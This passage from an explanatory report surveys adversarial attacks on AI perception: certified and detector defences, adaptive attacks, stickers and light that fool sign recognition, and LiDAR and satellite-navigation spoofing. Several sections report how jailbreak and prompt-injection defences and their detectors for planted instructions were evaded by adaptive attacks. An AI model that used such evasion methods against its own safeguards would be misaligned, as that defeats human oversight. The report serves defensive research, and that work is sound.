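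More noise gives a larger radius for the same probabilities, but it also obscures the picture, so *p*A falls. Later systems clean each noisy copy before classifying it, often with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. This lets developers use a classifier that was never trained on noisy pictures. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the cleaning step misestimates the noise and returns pictures unlike those the classifier was trained on. They searched for the noise that caused the most confusing errors and trained the classifier on the results, which gave the best certified accuracy so far on three standard image sets. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes certified radii as typically smaller than perturbations that people cannot see. Processing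 many noisy copies also makes every answer slower and more expensive.

### Detectors and the base rate

A detector leaves the model as it is and checks each input for signs of an attack. Its usefulness depends heavily on how common attacks are. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal inputs, and that 1 input in 10,000 is an attack. A million inputs then include 100 attacks and 999,900 normal inputs:

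- The detector catches 95 of the 100 attacks.
- It raises 9,999 false alarms.
- Of its 10,094 alarms, 95 are real, or about 1 in 106.

Catching every attack would hardly help, since only about 1 alarm in 101 would be real. People who receive mostly false alarms may stop paying attention to them. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help much more, but it would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500 to make half of the alarms real. The original detector is far more useful where attacks are common. If 1 input in 100 is an attack, 49% of its alarms are real.

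The calculation assumes that attackers don't try to evade the detector. But most detectors are neural networks too, and an attacker can look for an input that fools both the detector and the model. Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors that screen text for planted instructions. They gave their attack program each detector's score so that it could improve the wording of its attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three detectors and 71% of the time against the fourth. If attackers evaded the detector in the example 90% of the time, only about 1 alarm in 1,000 would be real.

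Adding more detectors did not solve the problem in those tests. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) proposes a layered defence for chatbots that look things up in documents, but reports that an attacker who has read the first layer's specification can defeat that layer. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as part of a defence, because they are easy to install and stop some careless attackers.

### Why published defences failed

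An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* recounts how often such attacks have succeeded. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten published detection methods. Researchers later broke seven of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, and thirteen more published between 2018 and 2020. Several developers had already tried adaptive attacks on their own defences and failed to break them.

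The seven defences from 2018 relied on obfuscated gradients, which hid the direction of attack without removing the weakness. For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of a few levels before the model processes the picture. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The harmful perturbations still exist, and an attacker can find them by calculating the gradient as if the rounding step were absent, which is a good enough approximation. If a defence adds randomness instead, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

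Similar but smaller failures appear on the leaderboard. An operation called MeanSparse, which evens out small variations inside a network, seemed to raise the leading model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced that accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the model's score without MeanSparse. The same thing happened with two other leading models. Another entry's robust accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when researchers attacked it with perturbations made on the model it was built from. These additions may have confused the standard attacks without making the models harder to fool.

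A defence can also exploit the attacker's goal. Some recent models have extra "dummy" classes for attacked pictures. A standard attack stops as soon as the label is wrong, and a dummy class is the easiest wrong label to reach. The system then converts the dummy class back into the correct answer, so the attack meets its goal but does no harm. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) argues that standard tests therefore severely overestimate the robustness of these models.

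Developers of language models have repeated many of these mistakes. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. The developers had typically tested against fixed lists of old attacks or with general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence. One defence relied on keeping a test prompt secret from attackers. The attack on it succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge, so secrecy helped only a little.

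### What a credible test includes

A credible test assumes the attacker knows how the defence works. The attack must also target the whole system, including any detector, and aim for a result that would cause harm. If the defence uses randomness, the attacker should average over it.

Testers should use several kinds of attack, including some that need no gradients, because a model's gradients can be misleading. RobustBench lists one defence with a robust accuracy of 18.50% in the standard test. That figure fell to 7.40% under more thorough attacks, including 30 restarts of a random search.

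The attacker also needs plenty of computing power. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence is not secure if an ordinary cluster of graphics cards can break it in a day. They also recommend using human attackers, at least for language models. In a competition they held, more than 500 participants collectively succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, compared with 69% for the automated search. The researchers then checked the successful attacks by hand, because an attack can fool the model that judges success as well as the model being tested.

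Such tests take a lot of expert time and are hard to compare, so RobustBench runs the same four attacks on every model and restricts which models can enter. Croce and colleagues accept only defences that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and do not run an optimisation while answering. Defences that break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder, but the researchers make an exception for those with proofs. They also publish the results of outside adaptive attacks, which is why the leaderboard includes the lower MeanSparse figures.

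*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) follows much of this advice. It proposes a defence that distorts the scores a service returns, so that an attacker who follows them moves in an unhelpful direction. The distortion is not random, so averaging does not remove it. The researchers tried two adaptive attacks, including one that reverses direction when it stops making progress, and reported whichever did better. Their defence held up better than two earlier ones, including Random Logit Scaling. However, two attacks are not many, and the defence would presumably do little against transfer attacks, which don't use the scores.

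Even a thorough test cannot prove that a defence works, because an attack the testers didn't try may still succeed.

### Whether robustness is improving

Models have become better at resisting small perturbations. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on attacked images rose from 44% to 74% in six years under the same set of attacks, and accuracy on ordinary images improved too. Larger models and more data produced similarly high accuracy under attack on ImageNet. Testing has also improved, so researchers are more likely to notice when a new defence merely hides its gradients.

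Part of the remaining gap may come from the test. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people pictures that had fooled their best model and estimated that about 10% of attacked pictures no longer fit their original labels. A person would get those wrong too, so a perfect score is neither possible nor desirable. The study was small, but their separate projection from training results also levelled off near 90%.

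Reaching that level by scale alone looks impractical. The researchers estimated that it would take about 10³⁰ operations, close to a billion times as many as their best model needed. That would take 25,000 high-end graphics cards about 3,000 years. The estimate extends a trend far beyond the data, and more efficient methods could greatly reduce the figure. But it covers only tiny pictures in ten classes, and measurements by Salvatore and colleagues suggest that more than scale is missing. Even in the most robust networks they examined, the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class is vastly larger than the set that people would assign to it.

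Attackers also have advantages that leaderboards don't measure. They can study a defence before choosing an attack, and they need only one method that works. Real attackers can also ignore the limit *ε*, which is only a rule of the test. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no current defence combines proof, practical strength and the ability to scale to the multimodal systems people use. The high success rates that Nie and colleagues measured against commercial models support this view. On balance, models have become harder to fool with small changes of a known kind, but a capable attacker who can choose the kind of change still has the advantage.

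Defences against printed patches have a mixed record. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks easily bypassed one defence, SAC, while another, PAD, withstood them. It attributes PAD's resistance partly to a large and complex component that makes gradients hard to use. The defences that failed in 2018 had also made gradients hard to use, so PAD may have resisted the attacks only because no one has tried the right one yet.

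## Stickers, signs and other objects that mislead cameras

Unlike an attacker who alters an image file, someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can't set every pixel exactly, because the image that reaches the model also depends on the printer, the weather, the camera and the car's position. A physical attack needs a pattern that still works when all of these change the image.

### Why printed perturbations usually fail

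Distance alone removes much of a faint perturbation. Suppose a car's camera has 2,000 pixels across a 60-degree view. A sign 60 centimetres wide spans about 208 pixels at 5 metres, but only about 35 at 30 metres. At 30 metres, each pixel averages light from a patch of the sign nearly 2 centimetres wide, so finer detail disappears.

If the camera moves slightly, the remaining detail lands on different pixels. The small changes may then stop reinforcing each other, leaving the perturbation with little more effect than random noise.

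Colour is another problem. Digital perturbations often change a pixel by no more than 8 levels out of 255. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and a passing cloud can change the colour of the whole sign by more than that. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), which tests printed patterns laid on roads, also considers the car's angle of approach and camera quality.

### Optimising over simulated views

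Attackers solve most of these problems by simulating them in advance. The standard method, expectation over transformation (EOT), looks for a pattern that works well on average across many views:

maximise E over *t* of [ *L*(*t*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ]

Here *t* is a random change of view, such as a rotation or a change in size or brightness, and E is the average over all these changes. At each step, the software draws a batch of random views and calculates how the loss in each one depends on the pattern's colours. It averages these gradients and adjusts the pattern. Details that help from one angle and hurt from another cancel out. The details that remain help from most angles and tend to be large, bold shapes that a camera can pick up from far away.

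A printed pattern doesn't have to be faint, either. The attacker usually drops the limit *ε* and confines the pattern to a small area, such as a sticker, where it can use any colour the printer can produce. Yan and Yin list 50 classic attacks and mark only two as physical, one of which is EOT.

The simulated views need to cover the conditions in which the object will be seen. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) simulated road signs with random tilts of 5 to 30 degrees, sizes from half to 1.2 times the original, and varying brightness and glare. They counted the errors in the simulated pictures, without using gradients, to find where on a sign a small light display would cause the most errors.

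EOT became widely known in 2017, when MIT researchers used it to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that an image classifier labelled it a rifle from most angles. For solid objects, the software renders a 3D model from different sides. Patterned glasses that fool face recognition rely on a similar idea.

### Stickers, light and shadows

Wang and colleagues list attacks that hide real traffic signs from recognition models, the earliest dating from 2017 and 2018. One of these, RP2, covers part of the sign with stickers and still works on some newer models. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers stuck two printed bars on a real 35 mph sign, covering about 19% of it, and photographed it from four distances of up to 4.6 metres. Four ordinary image networks got only 6 of 16 results right, compared with 12 when they used a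 new defence. The researchers had made the stickers to fool other models, so they did not test the defence against an attack designed to defeat it.

People can easily see such stickers, so researchers have looked for less noticeable ones. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes stickers placed along the edge of the sign. Another attack, AdvWT, imitates wear and damage. Automotive Testing Technology International reports that 32 people rated AdvWT's images nearly as natural as those of real damaged signs, and that the attack succeeded almost every time against small networks.

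Attackers can also project patterns of light onto a sign, which leave no trace once the light is switched off. *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes these attacks and proposes software that repairs the image before the model processes it. The software raised accuracy by an average of 54.8% on three recognition models. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) combines markings with light, using ink that is invisible until the attacker shines ultraviolet light on it. This attack succeeded at least 96.72% of the time against five common defences. A shadow of the right shape can also change a model's answer, and Wang and colleagues list shadows among the attacks that researchers have shown to work in the physical world.

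Attackers can target more than signs. The patterns in *Dirty Road Can Attack* steer a car out of its lane by misleading the software that keeps it centred. With eight printed pieces on the road, the attack succeeded 93.8% of the time against OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The researchers tested it in simulation and by feeding recorded attack data into a real car, but did not drive a car over the printed patterns. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes black-and-white stripes that make a camera system misjudge the distance to an obstacle. A system with two cameras estimates distance by finding the same point in both pictures, and repeated stripes can presumably make it match the wrong points. Signs can also carry written commands for robots that run on language models, which is a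 form of prompt injection.

### Tests on four commercial cars

Most of this evidence comes from tests of models rather than whole cars. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that earlier studies of hiding objects from self-driving software had all measured success frame by frame, without checking whether the car would do anything wrong. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) notes that an attack can make a model miss an object more than 70% of the time and still have no effect on a full driving system.

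The stickered stop sign that one car missed was part of the first large-scale test of such attacks on cars that people can buy. Wang and colleagues chose RP2, SIB and FTE, the three sticker attacks that had already hidden physical signs from models that weren't used to design them. None of the original teams had published code, so the researchers rebuilt the attacks and checked that they worked at least about as well as the originals. They made each attack with two public recognition models, which gave six versions.

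Of the four cars, one recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both. That made five functions to attack and 30 combinations. The researchers drove each car past each relevant sign three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

| Attack | Transfer success in its original paper | Combinations that worked on commercial cars |
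|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The other 28 combinations had no effect in any run. The two that worked did so in all three runs, and both hid a stop sign from the same car, the one that recognised both stop and speed limit signs. That car still recognised every altered speed limit sign. FTE had the best record on research models and had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper, but it failed on all four cars in this test. RP2 had the worst record on research models but worked on one of the cars. Success on research models was therefore a poor predictor of success on a particular car.

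Ningfei Wang, the study's lead author, said that anyone with open-source software, a computer with a graphics card and a colour printer could make the stickers (UC Irvine, 2025). But an attacker who couldn't test them on the right car would have little idea whether they worked.

The study was small. The researchers ran every test on a sunny afternoon at 5 mph, so an attack that worked reliably in these tests could still fail in rain or at dusk. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023. That estimate seems high because it counts every car from five brands based on one model per brand. To hide which cars they tested, they named five possible models, including one they had not tested. They reported the results to the manufacturers.

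### The memory effect

Many of the attacks may have failed because three of the four cars kept detected signs in memory. To measure this, Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving past the spot where it had been. The three cars kept the sign in memory in every run, even after only one second of exposure. A stop sign stayed on the display until the car had passed the spot, and a speed limit appeared as the car went by. Ordinary tracking software typically discards an object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign until they reached its location.

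On a car with this kind of memory, an attack that hides an object has to succeed at every chance of detection, while one that invents an object has to succeed only once, so the gap in difficulty grows with the number of chances. With 20 independent moments, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds overall with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An inventing attack that works only 10% of the time at each moment succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If both attacks have the same odds at each moment, inventing is never harder than hiding, because an attack that succeeds every time has also succeeded at least once.

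In practice, the moments are not independent, because a sticker that fools the camera at 20 metres will probably fool it at 19 metres too. If all 20 moments always went the same way, hiding would succeed 90% of the time and inventing 10%. The real success rates lie between these figures and those for independent moments, depending on whether the attack has a weak spot along the approach.

Wang and colleagues looked for such weak spots by printing the three attacks and testing them at up to 30 metres on the models they were made for. They then estimated how often each would hide a stop sign from a car with memory travelling at 25 to 35 mph.

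| Attack | Frames in which the sign was hidden | Worst distance range | Estimated success with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% of frames, at 5–10 m | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% of frames, at 5–10 m | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% of frames, at 15–20 m | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres, but this would be little use if the car detected the sign at 7 metres. The attacks hid the sign in an average of 39.1% of frames when tested on six other models, and their estimated success rate with memory taken into account was 12.6%.

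SIB also has a version that makes a system detect signs that aren't there. It was less effective frame by frame than the version that hides signs, but more effective once memory was taken into account. With memory, its estimated success was 87.6% on the original model and 64.2% on other models, compared with 45.1% and 12.4% for the hiding version. Memory also makes some improvements to an attack nearly useless. One refinement raised the share of frames in which RP2 produced a false sign by 22%, but raised its estimated success with memory only from 98.2% to 100%.

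Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed on commercial cars, because the car without memory recognised the stop sign in every run, with every version of the stickers. The slow test speed may also have made hiding a sign look harder than it is. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so it has far fewer chances to detect the sign in normal driving.

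When a car stores the signs it detects, a defence against hiding only has to reveal a sign once, while a defence against fake signs has to work at every moment. Manufacturers could counter fake signs by making cars wait for several detections before storing a sign, but that would make real signs easier to hide. Wang and colleagues did not test attacks that turn one sign into another, which are harder to predict because the result depends on whether a later reading replaces the stored one.

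### Newer attacks on sign recognition

If memory makes fake signs more effective, attacks that invent signs should work better on real cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of one such attack, DiffSign, on two commercial cars. DiffSign uses an image generator to make pictures that people see as graffiti or advertising and a model recognises as road signs. One example replaces the word "STOP" with a ghost. The software repeatedly adjusts the generator's inputs until a recognition model detects the chosen sign.

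DiffSign exploits the fact that people and models rely on different features to recognise signs. When the researchers removed the word from generated stop signs, only 19% of people still recognised them, but the model detected a stop sign in 82% of the images. When they changed the shape instead, the model's detection rate fell to 62%. A model that relied more on text would presumably be harder to fool this way.

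The researchers drove the two cars past a fake 5 km/h sign or a fake children-crossing sign, ten times in each setting, and cleared the cars' memory between runs. The cars displayed the fake signs 97% of the time, far above the 6.67% for hiding attacks. The attacks differ in design as well as purpose, so memory may not explain the whole gap. The test also measured only what the cars displayed, not whether they braked. In a simulator, a self-driving car stopped for the fake stop sign in all ten runs. It never stopped for the older fakes, at least partly because the software did not detect them until the car was close.

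In outdoor tests using a camera like those in a commercial self-driving system, the fake signs fooled a model in 83.3% of frames overall. The rate for the fake stop sign fell to 47.8% at night. Making a fake sign took 27 minutes on a single graphics card, compared with 47 minutes for the SIB method and 63 for FTE. Ma and colleagues attribute the shorter time to the generated images, which already work well from different views and so need less optimisation over simulated changes of view.

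Existing patch defences did not work well against DiffSign. NutNet cut the attack's success rate to 44%, but the model then detected only 4% of real signs. With NAPGuard, the model still detected 97% of real signs, but the attack succeeded 83% of the time. These defences look for unnatural patterns, and DiffSign's pictures look fairly natural.

DiffSign appears to be the only one of the newer attacks that researchers have tried on commercial vehicles. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes an attack that uses infrared light, which people can't see but many cameras can. Researchers tested it with a camera at positions a car might occupy, 4 to 9 metres from the sign, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time on average at almost all of them.

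Kühr and colleagues also used infrared light, from a spinning display that an attacker can switch on for one particular car. They report high success rates against 12 models at distances of up to 20 metres. The camera has to record a full turn of the display in one exposure, so the attack is mainly limited to dusk and night. It also works only on cameras without an infrared filter, so adding one is a simple defence for manufacturers.

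*Dynamic Deception* (2026) describes pedestrians who carry a printed pattern that a car mistakes for a stop sign. The car stopped, but only in a simulator. Because the pedestrians themselves also made the car more cautious, the researchers counted a stop as a success only if the software reported a stop sign at the time. The pattern also worked on a model and in a simulated town that the researchers had not used to design it.

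### Malicious use on public roads

There appears to be no documented case of anyone using an adversarial sticker, sign or light to attack cars on a public road. Some cases could have gone unnoticed, since a car that misses a sign because of an attack looks much like one that has made an ordinary mistake. The closest recent example, reported in TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), was an attempt to confuse Flock surveillance cameras, which record passing vehicles.

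Attackers may have easier options. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) reports that people who attack real AI systems tend to use simple methods rather than adversarial examples, and that security staff worry more about other threats. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover or remove it, which also affects human drivers.

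## False signals sent to sensors

Sensor spoofing uses light, radio waves or sound that a sensor can't distinguish from the real signal, so the sensor records a false measurement. A sticker or a fake sign, by contrast, changes the scene itself, which the camera records accurately. A false measurement can lead to a wrong answer even if the model processes it perfectly. Because the attack doesn't depend on a weakness in the model, adversarial training does little to prevent it.

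### How LiDAR measures distance

A LiDAR's laser pulse travels to an object and back, so the distance is

*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

where *t* is the time until the echo and *c* is the speed of light, about 30 centimetres per nanosecond. An echo after 67 nanoseconds reads as 10 metres, and an error of one nanosecond shifts the result by 15 centimetres. The sensor repeats the measurement in many directions to produce a point cloud, a 3D set of points in which software looks for cars and people.

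*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno et al., 2026) explains that a basic LiDAR treats any light that arrives while it is waiting as a possible echo. An attacker can therefore add false points with a laser of the same wavelength. The simplest way is to record the LiDAR's pulse and send it back, but the copy always arrives too late to make a false object appear closer than the attacker.

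To place a phantom closer to the car than their own position, attackers must predict when the LiDAR will fire. Suppose an attacker 30 metres from the car wants to create a phantom 10 metres from it. The attacker's light takes 100 nanoseconds to reach the car but must arrive 67 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fires, so it has to leave 33 nanoseconds before the LiDAR does. Attackers can predict this with older LiDARs because they fire in a fixed pattern.

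False light can also hide real objects, because a strong false pulse overrides a weaker real echo. An attacker who can predict the LiDAR's timing can move an object's points far into the distance, or so close that the sensor discards them. An attacker can also use a cruder method that needs no prediction, which is to flood the sensor with rapid pulses. A LiDAR that measures up to 200 metres waits about 1.3 microseconds for each echo, and a fast enough laser puts a false pulse into every wait, turning the object's points into scattered noise.

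Software can't easily repair LiDAR data after a jamming attack. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) notes that the false points are statistically indistinguishable from real ones in the point cloud. Its method tries to rebuild the scene from the sensor's raw signal, but most commercial LiDARs don't make that signal available.

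### Random timing and pulse fingerprints

Many newer LiDARs vary when they fire, so an attacker who can't predict the timing can't place a phantom accurately. If the firing time varied by up to a microsecond, for example, the phantom's points would scatter over 150 metres. Random timing does not stop flooding, because a flood covers every possible moment.

Some models also use pulse fingerprinting. They send two pulses with a randomly chosen gap between them and accept only echoes with the same gap. A flood can still match the gap by chance. If the sensor accepts gaps within a tolerance *T*, and the attacker's pulses are a time *A* apart, the chance of a match is roughly

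min(1, *T*/*A*)

With a tolerance of 50 nanoseconds, the chance of a match is 5% if the attack pulses are 1,000 nanoseconds apart, and a match is certain if they are 50 nanoseconds apart. But firing pulses more often overheats the attacker's laser, which then becomes too weak to override the real echo.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, got around this by firing rapidly only while the LiDAR was scanning the object they wanted to hide, so the laser could cool down the rest of the time. In stationary tests on two fingerprinted LiDARs, this removed 96% and 100% of the points in the target area, while an ordinary flood removed at most about 20%. A third fingerprinted model failed even against the ordinary flood.

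Manufacturers added random timing and fingerprinting to stop LiDARs from interfering with one another, not to resist attackers. More complex fingerprints would need more pulses, and so either more laser power, which could harm people's eyes, or less power per pulse, which would shorten the sensor's range.

Nonaka and colleagues built a chip that also varies the relative strength of the two pulses, so that a flood is less likely to match the fingerprint by chance. Both pulses travel the same path and lose the same share of their strength, so the ratio between them stays the same. The sensor accepts a pair only if both the gap and the ratio are close to what it sent. During a flooding attack, 73% of measurements of a pedestrian 40 metres away were correct with this check, and none were correct without it.

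That result is preliminary. The researchers scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the check to the recordings afterwards, not live on the chip. They tested one kind of attack, indoors. An attacker who relays the LiDAR's own pulses would copy both the gap and the ratio, so stopping that attack would require a separate defence.

### The road experiment

Sato and colleagues also tested LiDAR spoofing on a car moving at normal road speeds on a private road. Earlier tests on moving targets had reached at most 5 km/h. The researchers placed their equipment 2 metres from the lane. A pedestrian stood beside the lane, 10 metres in front of the equipment, so the approaching car would reach the pedestrian first. A person drove the car, which had a LiDAR on its roof, at up to 60 km/h. An infrared camera located the LiDAR by detecting the LiDAR's laser light, and a motor kept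 the attack laser aimed at it from up to 110 metres away. The device cost about $2,300, plus about $11,000 for laboratory equipment.

The researchers tested a LiDAR not known to use fingerprinting, and then one that is. The table shows how often the detection software missed the pedestrian during attacks at 60 km/h.

| Distance to pedestrian | No fingerprint, under attack | No fingerprint, no attack | Fingerprint, under attack | Fingerprint, no attack |
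|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |

A car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time. The attack on the first LiDAR hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was that close. A car relying on that sensor alone would probably have braked too late.

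The evidence is weaker for the fingerprinted LiDAR. The attack clearly worked beyond 40 metres, but at 20 to 30 metres it made no measurable difference, because the software missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack. Sato and colleagues attribute the lower success at close range to their equipment, which sometimes failed to detect the LiDAR light it needed to time the attack.

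Because no self-driving software controlled the car in these high-speed runs, the researchers also tested a small autonomous vehicle with an older LiDAR. The vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into it under attack, at no more than 5 km/h, a speed the researchers chose to avoid damage. In another test, the vehicle was travelling at 15 km/h when a phantom wall made it stop, and it stayed stopped for as long as the attack continued.

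The aiming system worked only on a flat, straight road and only when the LiDAR's height was known. Commercial robotaxis may also have defences that the researchers couldn't test. The researchers warned manufacturers before publishing. The experiment resolves the main practical doubt about the attack by showing that an attacker can keep a laser on a fast-moving sensor, but it doesn't show that a commercial robotaxi would crash.

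### False positions from LiDAR

Self-driving vehicles also use LiDAR to work out where they are. Software compares the latest scan with a map or an earlier scan and finds the shift and rotation that line them up best. If an attacker changes enough of the scan, the best match gives the wrong location for the vehicle.

In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) used false signals to mislead three common positioning programs on a wheeled robot outdoors. Removing points from the sensor data caused errors of 8.4, 6.1 and 4.2 metres, all more than the width of a typical lane. Adding a false wall caused errors of 4.8, 4.1 and 2.8 metres. On a local road, a car has to drift only 0.29 metres to touch the lane line.

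The attack's effect depended heavily on location. Where buildings surround a vehicle, the untouched part of the scan is enough to correct the match. In open areas, most of the useful features may lie in one direction, so a single laser can cover them. In simulations, choosing the site with a score for this weakness produced errors more than 12 times as large as choosing it at random. The attacker therefore has to know the route in advance, as with a bus on a fixed route. The robot also used only LiDAR for positioning, while many vehicles add other sensors.

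A successor attack, *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), works in places with many features. Its false wall is flat or L-shaped, so the errors all push the match in the same direction, and the wall moves back and forth so that the errors build up from scan to scan. In simulation, the attack caused an error of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for a fixed, curved wall.

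In a real indoor test, the new attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time on three positioning programs, two of which also used an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. The researchers got this figure by rerunning each program 100 times on recorded data, not by carrying out 100 separate attacks. The LiDAR was an older model with a predictable pattern, and the attack may not work well against one with random timing.

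The same paper proposes a defence that estimates the vehicle's movement without LiDAR, using inertial sensors and wheel rotation. If the LiDAR's estimate differs too much in direction or speed, the system ignores the LiDAR until the attack ends. In simulation, the defence caught 97% of attacks, and 96% of its alarms were correct. The second figure would be lower on ordinary roads because attacks there are rare, which is also why other detectors raise mostly false alarms.

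### Mirrors

An attacker can create false echoes with mirrors instead of a laser. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used about $60 worth of mirrors to redirect the LiDAR's own pulses. If a pulse travels 8 metres to a mirror and another 4 metres to a wall, then returns the same way, the LiDAR records an object 12 metres away, straight behind the mirror. A mirror tilted towards the sky can hide a real object, such as a traffic cone, because the pulses never return and the LiDAR records empty space.

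In tests on an experimental vehicle running a full set of self-driving software, such false echoes triggered emergency braking. Random timing and pulse fingerprints presumably would not help, because the light does come from the LiDAR. A camera may not help much either, since it sees the same reflection in the mirror.

### Why satellite navigation accepts false signals

A satellite navigation receiver also measures distance by timing. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time, and the receiver works out its own position from the arrival times of several signals. The signals travel only one way, so an error of one microsecond in an arrival time changes the measured distance by 300 metres.

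GPS, the US system, is the best-known satellite navigation system. Civil GPS signals typically have no encryption or authentication, as Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) note in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*. Their format is public, so anyone with suitable equipment can produce a convincing copy. The real signals are also extremely weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can easily overpower them. The attack isn't new. *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (2026) cites a portable GPS spoofer from 2008.

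Jamming is simpler than spoofing. A jammer drowns out the signals, so the receiver loses its position and the crew can usually tell that something is wrong. A spoofed receiver appears to work normally while it reports a false position.

### Incidents at sea and in the air

Unlike LiDAR spoofing, satellite-navigation spoofing is common outside the laboratory. Raymaker and colleagues looked for it in the positions that more than 367,000 ships broadcast between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They searched for impossible movements, such as a ship crossing land or exceeding 60 knots, and then for places where many ships appeared to move this way at the same time. The second step helped distinguish outside interference from faulty equipment and from crews deliberately broadcasting false positions.

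Researchers found 31 persistent hotspots of abnormal ship positions, at least 22 of which showed strong evidence of spoofing. Some were near wars, as in the Black Sea, but they also found unusual activity in the Gulf of Mexico and around the Canary Islands. Spoofing is probably more widespread than this, because the method ignores deviations of less than 5 kilometres unless they put a ship on land or imply an impossible speed. It would usually miss an attack that shifted a single ship by a few hundred metres.

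One GPS spoofing hotspot was in the Red Sea, where the 75,000-ton container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in May 2025 and stayed stuck for more than five weeks. Raymaker and colleagues attribute the grounding to spoofing, and they found the same pattern there five months earlier. They also found persistent spoofing in the Strait of Hormuz more than a year before the 2026 Iran war nearly halted shipping there.

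Aviation has the same problem, and governments have begun to assign blame. In October 2025, the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, condemned interference from North Korea and Russia. It endorsed an earlier finding that the interference had breached the 1944 convention on civil aviation, according to ICAO (2025).

The number of incidents is uncertain. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), from CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers, reports about 300 a day worldwide in January 2024 and more than 3,000 a day that August. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that ICAO recorded 36,253 events from January 2023 to September 2024, or about 57 a day. The article also cites a working group's estimate of 41,000 spoofed flights in a single month.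 These sources probably count different things, since one transmitter can affect hundreds of flights, and many totals combine jamming with spoofing.

The rise in GPS interference affecting aircraft is clearer than the total number of cases. Airline data in AviationPros' *EASA and IATA Publish Comprehensive Plan to Mitigate Risks of GNSS Interference* show a 220% increase in GPS signal losses between 2021 and 2024. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency revised its safety bulletin on the subject in July 2026 after analysing recent jamming and spoofing (EASA, 2026). Its director, Florian Guillermet, said that short-term measures such as raising pilots' awareness had so far contained the threat but that "more needs to be done" (Papageorgiou, 2026, *EASA-EUROCONTROL joint Action Plan for safe operations during GNSS interference*). The international pilots' federation lists unplanned diversions,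 reduced separation between aircraft and temporary airspace closures among the effects (IFALPA, 2026).

Many recent news reports describe jamming. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) describes a Finnair flight to Kuopio, Finland, that had to break off its approach and climb. It landed on time after changing runway and approach direction. A Danish naval officer blamed Russia for most of the jamming over Stockholm that month, while an analyst suspected a ship in the Baltic that had switched off its tracker.

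### What signal authentication covers

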